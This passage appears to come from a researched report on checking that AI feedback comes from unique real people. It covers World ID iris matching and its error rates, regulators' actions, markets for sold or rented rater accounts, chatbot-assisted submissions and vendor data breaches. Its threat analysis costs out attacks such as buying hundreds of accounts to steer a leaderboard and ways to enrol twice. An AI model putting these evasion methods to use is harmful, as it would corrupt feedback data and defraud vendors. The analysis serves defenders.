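2. It converts the iris images into a code and splits the code into random-looking fragments.
3. It sends the images and fragments to the person's phone, then deletes its own copies.
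4. The phone sends the fragments to a group of computers that search for the same person among everyone enrolled.
5. If they find no match, the app stores a verified World ID on the phone.

The iris code is a string of zeros and ones that records the texture of the iris at many points. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the Worldcoin Foundation and its contractors, gives its length as 12,800 bits. A second string, the mask, marks bits to ignore because an eyelash or eyelid covered part of the iris. To compare two eyes, the software calculates the share of usable bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. If 10,000 bits are usable in both codes and 2,000 of them differ, the distance is 0.2.

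Two random codes differ in about half their bits, a distance of about 0.5. Because people tilt their heads, the software tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each code and keeps the smallest distance, which lowers the average between different people's eyes to about 0.45. Two pictures of the same eye from separate enrolments typically differ by about 0.2, according to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of World's white paper from about 2023. The system treats any distance below a threshold between these two values as a match.

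A stolen database of iris codes would be a lasting problem, since nobody can change their irises. World therefore splits each code so that no single organisation can read it. For example, the Orb could hide the digit 7 by picking 4 and 8 at random and then choosing 5, because 4 + 8 + 5 ends in 7. Anyone who lacks one of the three digits learns nothing about the hidden digit. The organisations can still do arithmetic on the pieces. In the protocol that Bloemen and colleagues describe, three of them jointly calculate the distances between codes and reveal only whether the newcomer matched somebody.

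This protection fails if two of the three organisations pool their pieces. World launched a newer version in 2025, and Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States among the outside participants. Universities have little to gain from colluding and could badly damage their reputations by doing so. Least Authority, an outside security firm, reviewed code for the uniqueness check and the sign-up service in its *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report*. An audit like this can find programming errors, but it can't establish that the participants will keep their pieces apart.

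The search also detects only repeat enrolments. An invented iris code would match nobody and would pass, so the system relies on the Orb to ensure that each code comes from a real eye. INSS's *The Orb's Eye*, an analysis from the US National Defense University, lists tampering with Orb hardware among the risks. An attacker who controlled an Orb might be able to enrol thousands of people who don't exist.

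### Eighteen million chances of a mistake

World says it has verified more than 18 million people, as The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) reports. Each comparison between a newcomer and one of them has a small chance p of a false match. With N people enrolled, the chance that an honest newcomer falsely matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The system wrongly refuses about one in 55 honest newcomers if p is one in a billion, and about one in 55,000 if p is one in a trillion. Paravision's face-matching software would link each newcomer to nearly 60 strangers in a database this size.

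The number of people wrongly refused over the system's lifetime grows with the number of pairs of people. *Searching for Doppelgangers* compares this to the birthday problem. Two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Eighteen million people form about 162 trillion pairs. If one comparison in a billion gave a false match, World would have wrongly refused roughly 160,000 people by now, and at one in a trillion about 160.

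Scanning one eye isn't accurate enough to check whether someone has already enrolled, so the white paper describes two ways of using both. The system could refuse a newcomer when either eye matches an earlier enrolment, or only when both eyes do. The table applies these rules to 18 million people, using three sets of single-eye error rates from the white paper and treating errors in the two eyes as independent.

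| Source of the single-eye error rates | Honest newcomer refused if either eye matches | Honest newcomer refused only if both match | Repeat enrolment missed if both must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Daugman, inventor of the iris code | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.03% |
| NEC software in US government tests | 30% | Under 0.000001% | 9% |
| World's cautious early estimate for outdoor use | Nearly 100% | 0.002% | 1% |

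The white paper concludes that the either-eye rule stops working after a few million users and that World needs to require both eyes to match. But requiring both makes it easier to enrol twice, because the system misses a repeat if it fails to recognise either eye. If it missed 1% of repeats and every visit to an Orb were an independent attempt, someone who counts each visit as a $15 cost would spend about $1,500 per extra credential.

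An attacker might have more success by spoiling the image of their eye. NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, found that when the best iris software failed, the cause was nearly always a poor image, such as one of a closed eye or an eye looking away. The Orb therefore has to reject poor images, and the white paper describes a strict quality check for this.

World may no longer use the both-eyes rule. Bloemen and colleagues describe checking the second eye as protection against missed repeats, which fits the either-eye rule better. If World uses the either-eye rule, it needs a far lower single-eye false-match rate than any of the three in the table.

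Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that alcohol may cause false refusals by widening the pupils. This would be a problem for a system that lets people in when their irises match an earlier scan. An Orb checks that a person has not already enrolled, so a changed pupil would, if anything, help someone enrol twice by making the two scans less alike.

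Someone who is wrongly refused may find it hard to appeal. In the protocol of Bloemen and colleagues, nobody learns which earlier code caused the match. This secrecy protects the earlier person, but it also prevents anyone from comparing the two people to show that they are different.

### Which error rates outsiders have checked

The white paper claims a false-match rate of one in 40 trillion. At that rate, World would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 2.2 million. The paper gives the chance of two different eyes having a distance below 0.38 as 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the square of that number is almost exactly one in 40 trillion. World therefore seems to have calculated the claimed rate by assuming that false matches are independent between a person's two eyes. The white paper cites no outside test of the rate.

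World ran its own test on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people, and the software classified every pair correctly. Even if all of these had been independent comparisons between different people, zero errors would rule out only false-match rates above about one in 830,000, at 95% confidence. The comparisons weren't independent, because 303 people form fewer than 46,000 pairs of people. World acknowledges in the white paper that a larger and more diverse dataset is needed.

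*IRIS Performance Card*, also from World, reports a second in-house test with 98 people. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the software missed fewer than one in 10,000 genuine matches. On a public set of images from 132 people, it missed 0.6% of genuine matches at a false-match rate of one in 10,000. Other researchers can get those images and repeat the test, but results at one in 10,000 are weak evidence of how the software performs at one in a trillion.

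Independent tests of other iris software cover larger populations. In 2018 NIST tested systems on a database of 160,000 people. With its threshold set to wrongly match one in a thousand people who weren't enrolled, the best system missed about one in 150 who were. At the same threshold with 18 million enrolled, it would wrongly match about 11% of newcomers. A stricter threshold would reduce this but miss more people trying to enroll again. In an earlier NIST test with 1.6 million people, some systems missed under 1.5%. Using both eyes halved the misses, so software that combines the evidence from both eyes can do better than the simple both-eyes rule in the table, which roughly doubles misses.

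Daugman writes in *Quick Primer* that NIST's tests confirmed the false-match rates he had predicted from theory long before anyone had enough data to check them. This gives some support to World's calculation, which starts from the same theory. But the 2018 test predates World ID, and blurrier pictures or different software could change the error rate. An outside laboratory would need iris images of many thousands of people, taken with the Orb, to test World's figure properly.

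### Accounts, recovery and weaker credentials

Until April 2026, a World ID was tied to the device its owner enrolled with. World ID 4.0 replaced this with an account that works on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Each account is a record in a public registry and has several keys that can create proofs for it, according to Coinlive. An owner who loses a phone can cancel its key and use another, and can choose a recovery agent to help if every key is lost.

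This deals with the lost-phone problem from the previous section without giving anyone a second credential, because the owner keeps the same record. But a thief could take over the account by tricking the recovery agent. Having several keys may also make an account easier to share with a buyer.

The new version also uses one-time nullifiers, which a group of outside servers helps to generate. This should make coercion less damaging in much the same way as the joint calculation Buterin discusses. One-time use could be a problem for vendors, who can spot a second account only if the nullifier repeats. World still advertises one account per person, so the nullifier presumably repeats when someone tries the same action twice, such as opening a rater account, but differs between actions. Vendors should confirm this before relying on it.

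Some people have a World ID without having had an Orb scan their irises. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of verification, based on a selfie, an official ID or an Orb scan, and each client company chooses which to require. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* ranks the selfie as the weakest and the Orb as the strongest. According to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option*, World first tried its passport credential, which did not require an iris scan, in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea. A person with two passports might pass that check twice, so a vendor that accepts "World ID" without specifying the Orb gets much weaker protection against duplicate accounts.

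Worldcoin's *Proof of Personhood*, an older guide for developers, recommends the weakest credential that costs more to fake than an attacker would gain. It advises against the phone credential for a $250 promotion but says it is enough for something worth a few cents. Another edition of the guide recommends the Orb whenever users have a financial incentive, which would include paid raters.

This advice works for an earner but can mislead a voting site, where one false vote may be worth less than a cent. The site should compare the total cost of the accounts an attack needs with the value of the whole result.

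### Why regulators have intervened

Data protection authorities in several countries have acted against World, mostly over consent, deletion or the scanning of children. The table lists the main decisions.

| Place | Decision | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024: the regulator ordered a halt for up to three months | Poor information, children's data, no way to withdraw consent |
| Portugal | March 2024: the regulator ordered a 90-day halt | Children's data, difficulty of deletion |
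| Hong Kong | May 2024: the privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning | Unnecessary and excessive collection |
| South Korea | September 2024: the regulator fined World about 1.1 billion won | Poor information about data use and transfers abroad |
| Germany | December 2024: Bavaria's regulator ordered a proper deletion procedure | Deletion, and consent for some processing |
| Brazil | January 2025: the regulator banned payment for scans | Payment interferes with free consent |
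| Kenya | May 2025: the High Court ordered World to delete data | Consent obtained with tokens, no proper impact assessment |
| Indonesia | May 2025: the government suspended World's registration | Problems with the local operators' registration |

World has usually given new users its own cryptocurrency. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal Security, wrote about a 19-year-old in Nairobi signing up to get $40 in tokens. The regulators in Brazil and the court in Kenya doubted that people who need money can freely consent to a scan when they are paid for it. World's site still offers rewards to newly verified people and describes the rewards as a way to celebrate participation. A vendor that required an iris scan to get work would face the same objection, perhaps in a stronger form, because a rater who refused could lose their whole income.

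Deletion conflicts with the purpose of the check. If World erases every trace of someone's iris code, that person can visit another Orb and get a second credential. Preventing this means keeping some trace of the code, so the deletion is incomplete. World appealed against the Bavarian decision and argued that its split codes are anonymous. Splitting the codes does protect people, because no single organisation can read them. But the organisations together can still recognise the same eyes years later, as the search requires, so the data may not be anonymous in the sense that matters to the person.

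The privacy of enrolment also makes it harder to keep children out. The Orb doesn't need a name or date of birth, so staff have to check ages some other way, such as by looking at ID, even though the system is meant to make ID unnecessary.

After the April 2026 launch, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* still listed Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places where World was banned or under regulatory enforcement. The restrictions varied. For example, World tested its passport credential in South Korea, while Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning altogether. The initial orders in Spain and Portugal were temporary, and World later agreed to stay out of Spain until the Bavarian regulator finished its work. Biometric Update reported in May 2025 that Kenyan members of parliament wanted proof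 of World's claim that it had deleted the data.

Indonesia isn't on the 2026 list. The dispute there may have ended, or the list may be incomplete. Either way, a developer that required Orb scans from raters worldwide could not expect the scans to be available in every country where it recruits.

### Who uses World ID

World had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026 and reported more than 18 million in October, so enrolment seems to have grown slowly. At the higher figure, about one person in 450 worldwide has an Orb credential. Axios reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

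Figures for actual use are harder to interpret. In the spring, Tools for Humanity's product chief, Tiago Sada, said people had used their credentials 150 million times. By July, World was reporting more than 475 million proofs, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Use may have tripled in about three months, or one use may involve several proofs.

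Companies including Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign have integrated World ID. On Zoom, a participant can scan their face to show that it matches the photograph from their Orb enrolment. A vendor could use a similar check to confirm who is working. World also lets people pass their proofs to AI agents that act for them, so a valid proof doesn't always mean that a person is at the keyboard. A company collecting human judgements would have to refuse proofs that come from agents.

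On 18 October 2026 World launched a package for banks, its first product for a particular industry. It combines World ID with the Zoom check and the system for agents. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that big financial firms are adopting the technology and will keep Orbs in their offices. But the press release, as The Block describes it, names no bank, gives no price, and says only that Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and two other companies will help explore how the package could work. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that a Bain affiliate is an investor in World, so Bain's interest is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary customer's would be.

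None of the partners in these announcements is a rater vendor or a site where people vote on AI models, and none is described as using World ID to check feedback. World plans to charge applications a fee. A fee of a few cents per person would hardly matter to a vendor, but it might matter to a site with hundreds of thousands of unpaid voters.

Moynahan objects that World checks people with a single biometric at a single moment and wasn't built for companies. His company sells protection against deepfakes, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. World replies that its new accounts let a business confirm that the same verified person is present throughout a session. For paid rating, that would be more useful than a single check at sign-up if it tests the person's face and not just a key on their phone.

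### Altman's two roles

Altman co-founded World and is the chief executive of OpenAI. At the April launch, he repeated World's usual argument that people need a way to tell humans from AI. Critics point out that he benefits both from the spread of AI systems and from the demand for protection against them. This is a good reason to want outside evidence for World's claims, though it doesn't make the protection worthless.

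The two roles would create a more specific conflict if World ID controlled who gives feedback. OpenAI competes for places on Arena's leaderboard. If Arena counted only voters with an Orb credential, an organisation co-founded by the head of OpenAI would influence who could vote on OpenAI's models and those of its competitors. It could in theory issue credentials to people who don't exist. There is no evidence that World has done this, but a rival developer could reasonably object to the arrangement.

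Sada told Fortune that people don't have to give Altman or anyone else at the company their photo, and that everything is open source and auditable. This is a fair answer to the worry about photographs, but a less convincing one to the worry about false credentials. Publishing the code lets outsiders see what an Orb should do, but somebody still has to confirm that each Orb runs that code. And because no one can read the split database, an auditor can't search it for fabricated iris data.

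## Verified accounts that are sold, rented or worked by someone else

A real person with a genuine passport and no other account can pass phone checks, ID checks, background checks and iris scans at sign-up, then give somebody else the password. Better forgery detection doesn't prevent this, because nothing the person submitted was false.

In account renting, the verified owner keeps the account and is paid to let another person work or vote through it. In a sale, the owner gives up the account for a single payment. A verified rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer.

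### The market for rater accounts

AlgorithmWatch found people in Facebook and WhatsApp groups trading Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific accounts. Its reporters posed as "Bartolome", a man with Spanish residency and a Spanish phone number. A contact with a Kenyan number offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, and claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they didn't find out whether it would have approved the account.

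Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller asked $70 for a European account that he said paid $35 an hour. After receiving the $70, he asked for $30 for extra software, and after receiving that, he asked for another $50. The reporters refused to pay more and never got an account. The $70 price in the leaderboard example matches this seller's first asking price and is quite possibly too low.

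In the second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner who would give 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. They spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. Another, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he didn't know why. A man in India offered access to an Indian account for $25, but few people want Indian accounts because the pay is low.

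These people were looking for business, and some may have exaggerated. But if the manager was telling the truth, Outlier's monitoring had caught accounts that its sign-up checks had let through. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany also told the reporters that the company had started banning many more people. AlgorithmWatch asked whether Outlier could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work, but got no direct answer.

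According to a summary of Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, at least 100 Facebook groups offered real and fake accounts for this kind of work, and Facebook removed about 40 for breaking its rules. Internal records showed that Scale AI had fought such fraud and restricted users from some countries. The number of groups is a poor measure of how many working accounts change hands, since some sellers may deliver nothing, as the one who took $100 from Bartolome did.

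Other gig workers trade accounts too. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found Facebook groups openly named for renting and selling Uber and DoorDash accounts (reported in Fortune, 2025). Passengers can compare a driver with the photo in the app, but nobody meets a rater in person to make the same check.

Renting an account doesn't always give one person extra influence. If a Kenyan mathematician works through one Canadian account, the developer still gets one person's judgements, which may be good, but it pays the Canadian rate for them and mistakes them for Canadian preferences. If four people share 40 accounts, the developer counts four raters as 40. The sign-up records look the same in both cases.

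### What an account is worth to an earner and a steerer

If Bartolome had paid the full $150 and received the account, he would have recovered the money in just over four hours of work at the advertised $35 an hour, or in under nine if half the pay went to the owner. Someone who could earn $10 an hour on their own account would gain only $7.50 an hour by using the shared one, so they would need 20 hours to recover the $150. The purchase would still be worthwhile if the account lasted a month.

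Sharing the pay also protects the person working the account, who owes the owner nothing in a week without tasks. Someone who buys an account loses the whole price if the vendor blocks it on the second day. But a worker who shares the pay has to trust the owner to pass on the wages, since they go to the owner first.

Someone who wants to steer a public leaderboard can't pay account owners out of earnings, because votes earn nothing. At $150 per account, the attacker who needs 450 accounts would have to come up with $67,500 in advance. The contact who claimed to supply ten accounts a day would need 45 days to provide them. If half the sellers took the money and disappeared, each working account would cost twice as much. The attacker would also depend on up to 450 owners to keep quiet, and would need all of them to verify again if the site repeated its check.

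Paid rating differs because the rented accounts earn wages. In the earlier example, six accounts supplied 3% of a dataset, with 500 comparisons each. If a comparison took three minutes, one account would earn $875 at $35 an hour, and the steerer would keep about $440 after giving half to the owner. These wages could cover the cost of an attack of that size. The main obstacle is that raters can't choose which comparisons they get.

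### People who passed the test for an operator

The Idena network offers much better evidence on renting than the Facebook groups do, because its transactions are public. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. To prove they were human, members had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes, at a fixed time every one to three weeks, and those who passed could earn cryptocurrency. The researchers conclude that the puzzles kept bots out in those years and estimate that almost nobody could pass for more than two accounts at once, so the test worked as a uniqueness check.

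Operators soon began recruiting people to take the test. The recruits solved the puzzles, while the operators held the secret keys to the recruits' accounts and collected the rewards. A Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 recruits paid in local currency, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts.

In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join openly declared pools, which allowed the researchers to measure the practice. They examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, looking for accounts that made the same transaction at the same moment or one after another, and for rewards that flowed into a single wallet. All 31 showed signs that the operator held the members' keys. Counting pools that sent each other money as one business left 23 operators. By May 2022 these 23 controlled at least about 40% of the network's accounts and the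 distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them held about 19% of the accounts.

An account generally earned $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour of work. The study doesn't establish how much of this the recruits received. It estimates typical hourly income at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so half an hour at local rates would have cost an operator $0.36 to $1.09. The figure given earlier, roughly $20 a month for a validated account, suggests that some operators paid much more. Either way, if a check is open to people anywhere in the world, an attacker only has to pay what the poorest people who can pass it will accept.

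Ohlhaver and colleagues call the recruits puppets, meaning people who didn't understand what they were giving up. They infer this from the operators' control of the keys and from the lack of complaints, legal disputes or advertising that an honest service would have produced. Some recruits may have understood the deal and preferred cash. The difference doesn't matter to a voting site, because the operator controls the account either way. The share could be higher than 40%, because the researchers left out the smaller pools. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, but their findings are unfavorable to it.

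### World IDs for $30

In May 2023 the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World wasn't operating, were buying credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The lowest price was $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The company replied that the main problem was people reselling verified World IDs, not iris scans, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. The company had detected several hundred cases of fraud, at a time when over 1.7 million people had signed up.

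Biometric Update noted that BlockBeats hadn't made clear whether the scans on offer were genuine or whether anyone had used them successfully. More recently, ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency fraud investigator, also alleged that a black market in verified accounts had emerged, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

At $30 each, the 450 accounts for the leaderboard attack would cost $13,500. That is 115 times the price of US phone codes, but still low for a check that compares both eyes with millions of others. The Orb's accuracy has almost no effect on this price. In 2023 a World ID had few uses, so its owner gave up little by selling it. The price should rise if people need their World ID to use a bank or a dating app.

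### Verified people who let a chatbot answer

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use from ChatGPT histories instead of guessing it from the style of the answers. They obtained the histories and work records of 408 people on Prolific, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the chats to the work records by time, and a language model judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used it for a study at least once, 5% of them produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

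More than half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something subjective, such as a preference. Raters who compare two model answers give this kind of response. Prolific's optional detector, released in May 2025, screens only free text. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

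Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so it may be more common in professional rating than in short surveys. The 1% figure covers only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the figure.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk did far worse than Prolific when Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on both in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied questions out and pasted long text in, who pasted text for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small and the researchers couldn't confirm any individual case, but the difference is far too large to be chance. All the participants had approval rates above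 98%, so a good record on the platform didn't guarantee that people wrote their own answers.

About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. A few people may have run many of the accounts and used AI to fill in the answers.

Estimates of the number of fully automated respondents conflict. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable AI text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to tell people from AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. People at home may pay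 less attention than people in front of a researcher, so some of the online participants who failed were probably careless humans.

None of these studies measured work at a vendor such as Outlier or Mercor. Raters who write model answers do work closer to what *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) calls text-rich crowd work, where reported AI use approaches one third. Buyers don't always notice AI use or act on it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written answers, and about one in seven of the 44 kept those answers without special treatment.

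AI answers can have the same effect as extra identities. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled each other more than human ones did. If ten verified raters ask the same chatbot to judge the same comparison, the developer may get something close to one opinion counted ten times, even though all ten are real people with one account each.

### Making an account harder to hand over

The usual remedies are repeated face checks, device binding (locking the account's secret key inside one phone) and penalties that revoke the owner's verified identity.

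| Remedy | If the owner sold the account | If the owner rents it out | If the owner uses a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated face check | The buyer fails unless the owner returns | The owner can return for each check | No effect |
| Device binding | The owner must hand over the phone | The owner can approve each login | No effect |
| Loss of identity | The owner may not care | Works if the owner needs the identity | Works if the vendor can prove it |

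On Idena, repeated checks did little against renting, because operators paid members to come back. To disrupt renting, a vendor would have to ask for a selfie at random moments and allow only a few minutes to respond, so that the owner had to be available whenever the other person worked. Even then, an owner who receives half the pay for 20 hours a week at $35 an hour makes $350 a week and would probably agree to a selfie a day. The owners of 450 accounts who had each received a single payment would be less willing, so random checks would work better against a steerer than against an earner.

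Frequent checks also make it more likely that an honest rater will be wrongly refused. If each check has a 3% chance of wrongly refusing an honest rater, and the errors are independent, a rater who takes 20 checks in a month has a 46% chance of being refused at least once.

World has proposed comparing the user's face with the enrolled one on the user's own phone, which keeps the picture private. But this means that the person under suspicion owns the equipment that performs the test. As Ohlhaver and colleagues note, World concedes in its white paper that nobody can be sure the phone is running the right software or that the camera image is real.

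Device binding stops people from copying a key and selling it to strangers by message, but they can still pass on whatever the key unlocks. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person show a European identity wallet to an issuer and receive k anonymous tokens, each good for one session at any given website. The wallet proves that its key is on the owner's phone, but the owner can give the tokens to anyone. A website can't distinguish a rented token from one that the owner has given to their own software.

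The proposal therefore relies on its limit of k sessions per issuer on a given site in each period. An owner can't sell more than that, and loses every session they sell. With k set to 1, an owner who rents out their session can't use the site for that period. This deters people who want to use the site, but someone who has never voted on Arena loses nothing by selling a year of votes. The planned wallets also don't yet enforce the limit, because a user can delete one pseudonym, create another and collect k more tokens.

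Idena tried to make buyers distrust sellers. It locked away 20% of each account's rewards and let anyone with the secret key withdraw them, but withdrawing them destroyed the identity. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's money and then empty the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit this with discouraging sales, after which operators began paying people for their time instead. World planned a similar measure that would let people return to an Orb to have their World ID reissued, but it hadn't introduced this by December 2023. Neither measure does much about renting, where the owner and the operator both gain from continuing the arrangement.

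A ban deters an owner only if they have more to lose than the rent. Suppose an owner gets $150 a week in rent and has a 5% chance each week of losing the account. If they never wanted to do the work themselves, a ban would only end the rent. If it also cost them $5,000 in other income, the expected loss would be $250 a week, which is more than the rent brings in.

To impose that larger loss, vendors would have to share lists of banned people, or an issuer would have to cancel the person's credential. Personhood credentials are designed to prevent this kind of tracking. Losing one's only identity would also be a severe punishment for a family that shares an account or a worker the vendor banned by mistake.

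A site can instead reduce what a group of accounts gains by acting together. Idena gave each declared pool a single vote, so by May 2022 pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted this because declared pools were cheaper to run and they mostly wanted money. Someone who wants votes in order to steer the results would not declare a pool, so a voting site would have to identify pools by their behaviour.

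Attempts to stop participants from using chatbots have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they found signs of AI use in none of the 50 participants they asked not to use it, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask. These numbers are too small to prove that asking works, but it is easy to do.

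Prolific added checks for automated behaviour in February 2026. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, claims they were 100% accurate in internal tests, and the company pays customers double the cost of any response from an AI agent. But a person who reads a chatbot's advice and then clicks the answer by hand may well pass the checks, because they don't behave like a bot.

Because a few workers account for most AI use, a vendor could achieve more by judging each worker's record than by inspecting single answers. Without the top 5% of workers, the rate of AI use in the study by Sehgal and colleagues would have fallen from 1.00% to 0.40%. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first task and inviting back only the people who did it well. But an invited account is worth more to a renter, so a rater vendor would still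 need to check who does the second task.

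## What raters lose in privacy

Repeated selfie checks make an account harder to rent out, but each one gives a company another picture of the rater's face. If thieves later steal the company's files, honest raters have the most to lose because their names and documents are real.

### What each check leaves behind

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers Outlier and the company's other rater platforms. When a rater signs up, and regularly afterwards, Scale AI and its service providers may collect selfies, ID images and video or audio recordings, and may use them to measure the rater's face. Scale AI keeps the measurements for up to two years after the rater last uses the service. It keeps the ID images and recordings for as long as its purposes and legal duties require, with no fixed limit. Raters can ask for deletion by email.

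| Check | What remains | Who holds it | How long | Can the person change it after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Phone number | Platform | At OpenAI, 30 days after the user deletes the account | Yes |
| Payment | Bank details, tax number | Vendor, payment company | Often years, because of tax law | Bank account yes, tax number rarely |
| Government ID | Image with name, birth date and document number | Verification company, vendor | No fixed limit at Scale AI | Only the document number |
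| Face match | Selfies, face measurements | Verification company, vendor | Measurements up to two years after last use at Scale AI | No |
| Background check | Past jobs, education, any convictions | Screening company, vendor | Varies | No |
| Personhood credential | A nullifier at each service, perhaps a passport number at the issuer | Services, issuer | As long as they need to block repeats | The secret, if the issuer allows it |
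| Orb scan | Iris code in fragments | Several organisations | As long as they search for duplicates | No |

An attacker can also use a stolen licence image and a selfie of the licence holder to open an account in that person's name. Face-swapping software can animate the selfie, and a background check on the name will find no problems. A breach at one vendor can therefore make it easier to open accounts under extra identities at all the others.

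Payment records also create a privacy risk. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *Paidwork Under Investigation for Data Breach of Over 23 Million User Records* (2026) reports that somebody leaked 11 gigabytes of files in July 2026 from Paidwork, a platform that pays people for small online tasks. It says the files may include birth dates and bank account numbers. The law firm is looking for clients, so its account calls for some caution, but its figure of 23.3 million records comes from the breach-tracking service Have I Been Pwned.

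### The Mercor breach

The best-documented breach at a rater vendor, Mercor, began with LiteLLM, another organisation's open-source library for connecting applications to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP hid code in the library that harvested login credentials. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack.

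Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to raters dated 25 June, confirmed that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. Each letter listed the recipient's stolen data, but the copy on the Massachusetts state website leaves that part blank. Mercor offered two years of free credit monitoring to anyone who enrolled by 1 October. This offer would be consistent with the theft of Social Security numbers, but it doesn't prove that any were stolen.

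On the same day, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor said the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. Even 1% of five million would be 50,000 people. Raters received a first email in early April and then waited well over two months to learn what the intruder had taken from them.

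Hackers and plaintiffs allege a much larger theft. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published included two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, breaks down the alleged theft using public reports that the plaintiffs cite.

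| Alleged contents | Alleged size |
|---|---|
| Candidate records, including résumés, contact details and Social Security numbers | About 211 GB |
| Interview videos and identity checks, including government ID documents | About 3 TB |
| Source code and internal systems | About 939 GB |

If these figures are right, nearly three quarters of the data came from interviews and identity checks. But video takes up far more space than text, so the size is a poor guide to how many people had a passport image stolen. The accounts also differ on who was responsible. The plaintiffs say TeamPCP claimed the attack, while Nolan reports that Lapsus$ claimed it and that security researchers believe the two groups have begun working together.

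The first lawsuits came on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four in the federal court for Northern California that month, all from independent contractors who had found AI training work through Mercor. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data of more* describes one by Lisa Gill, of Hawaii, who estimates that there were more than 40,000 victims. Forty thousand is under 1% of Mercor's experts, so Gill's estimate and Mercor's "very limited subset" could both be right.

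By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a Texas case that also names Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, trained AI models on recorded interviews, and passed on background checks in violation of federal rules. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. None of this coverage mentions a ruling or a settlement.

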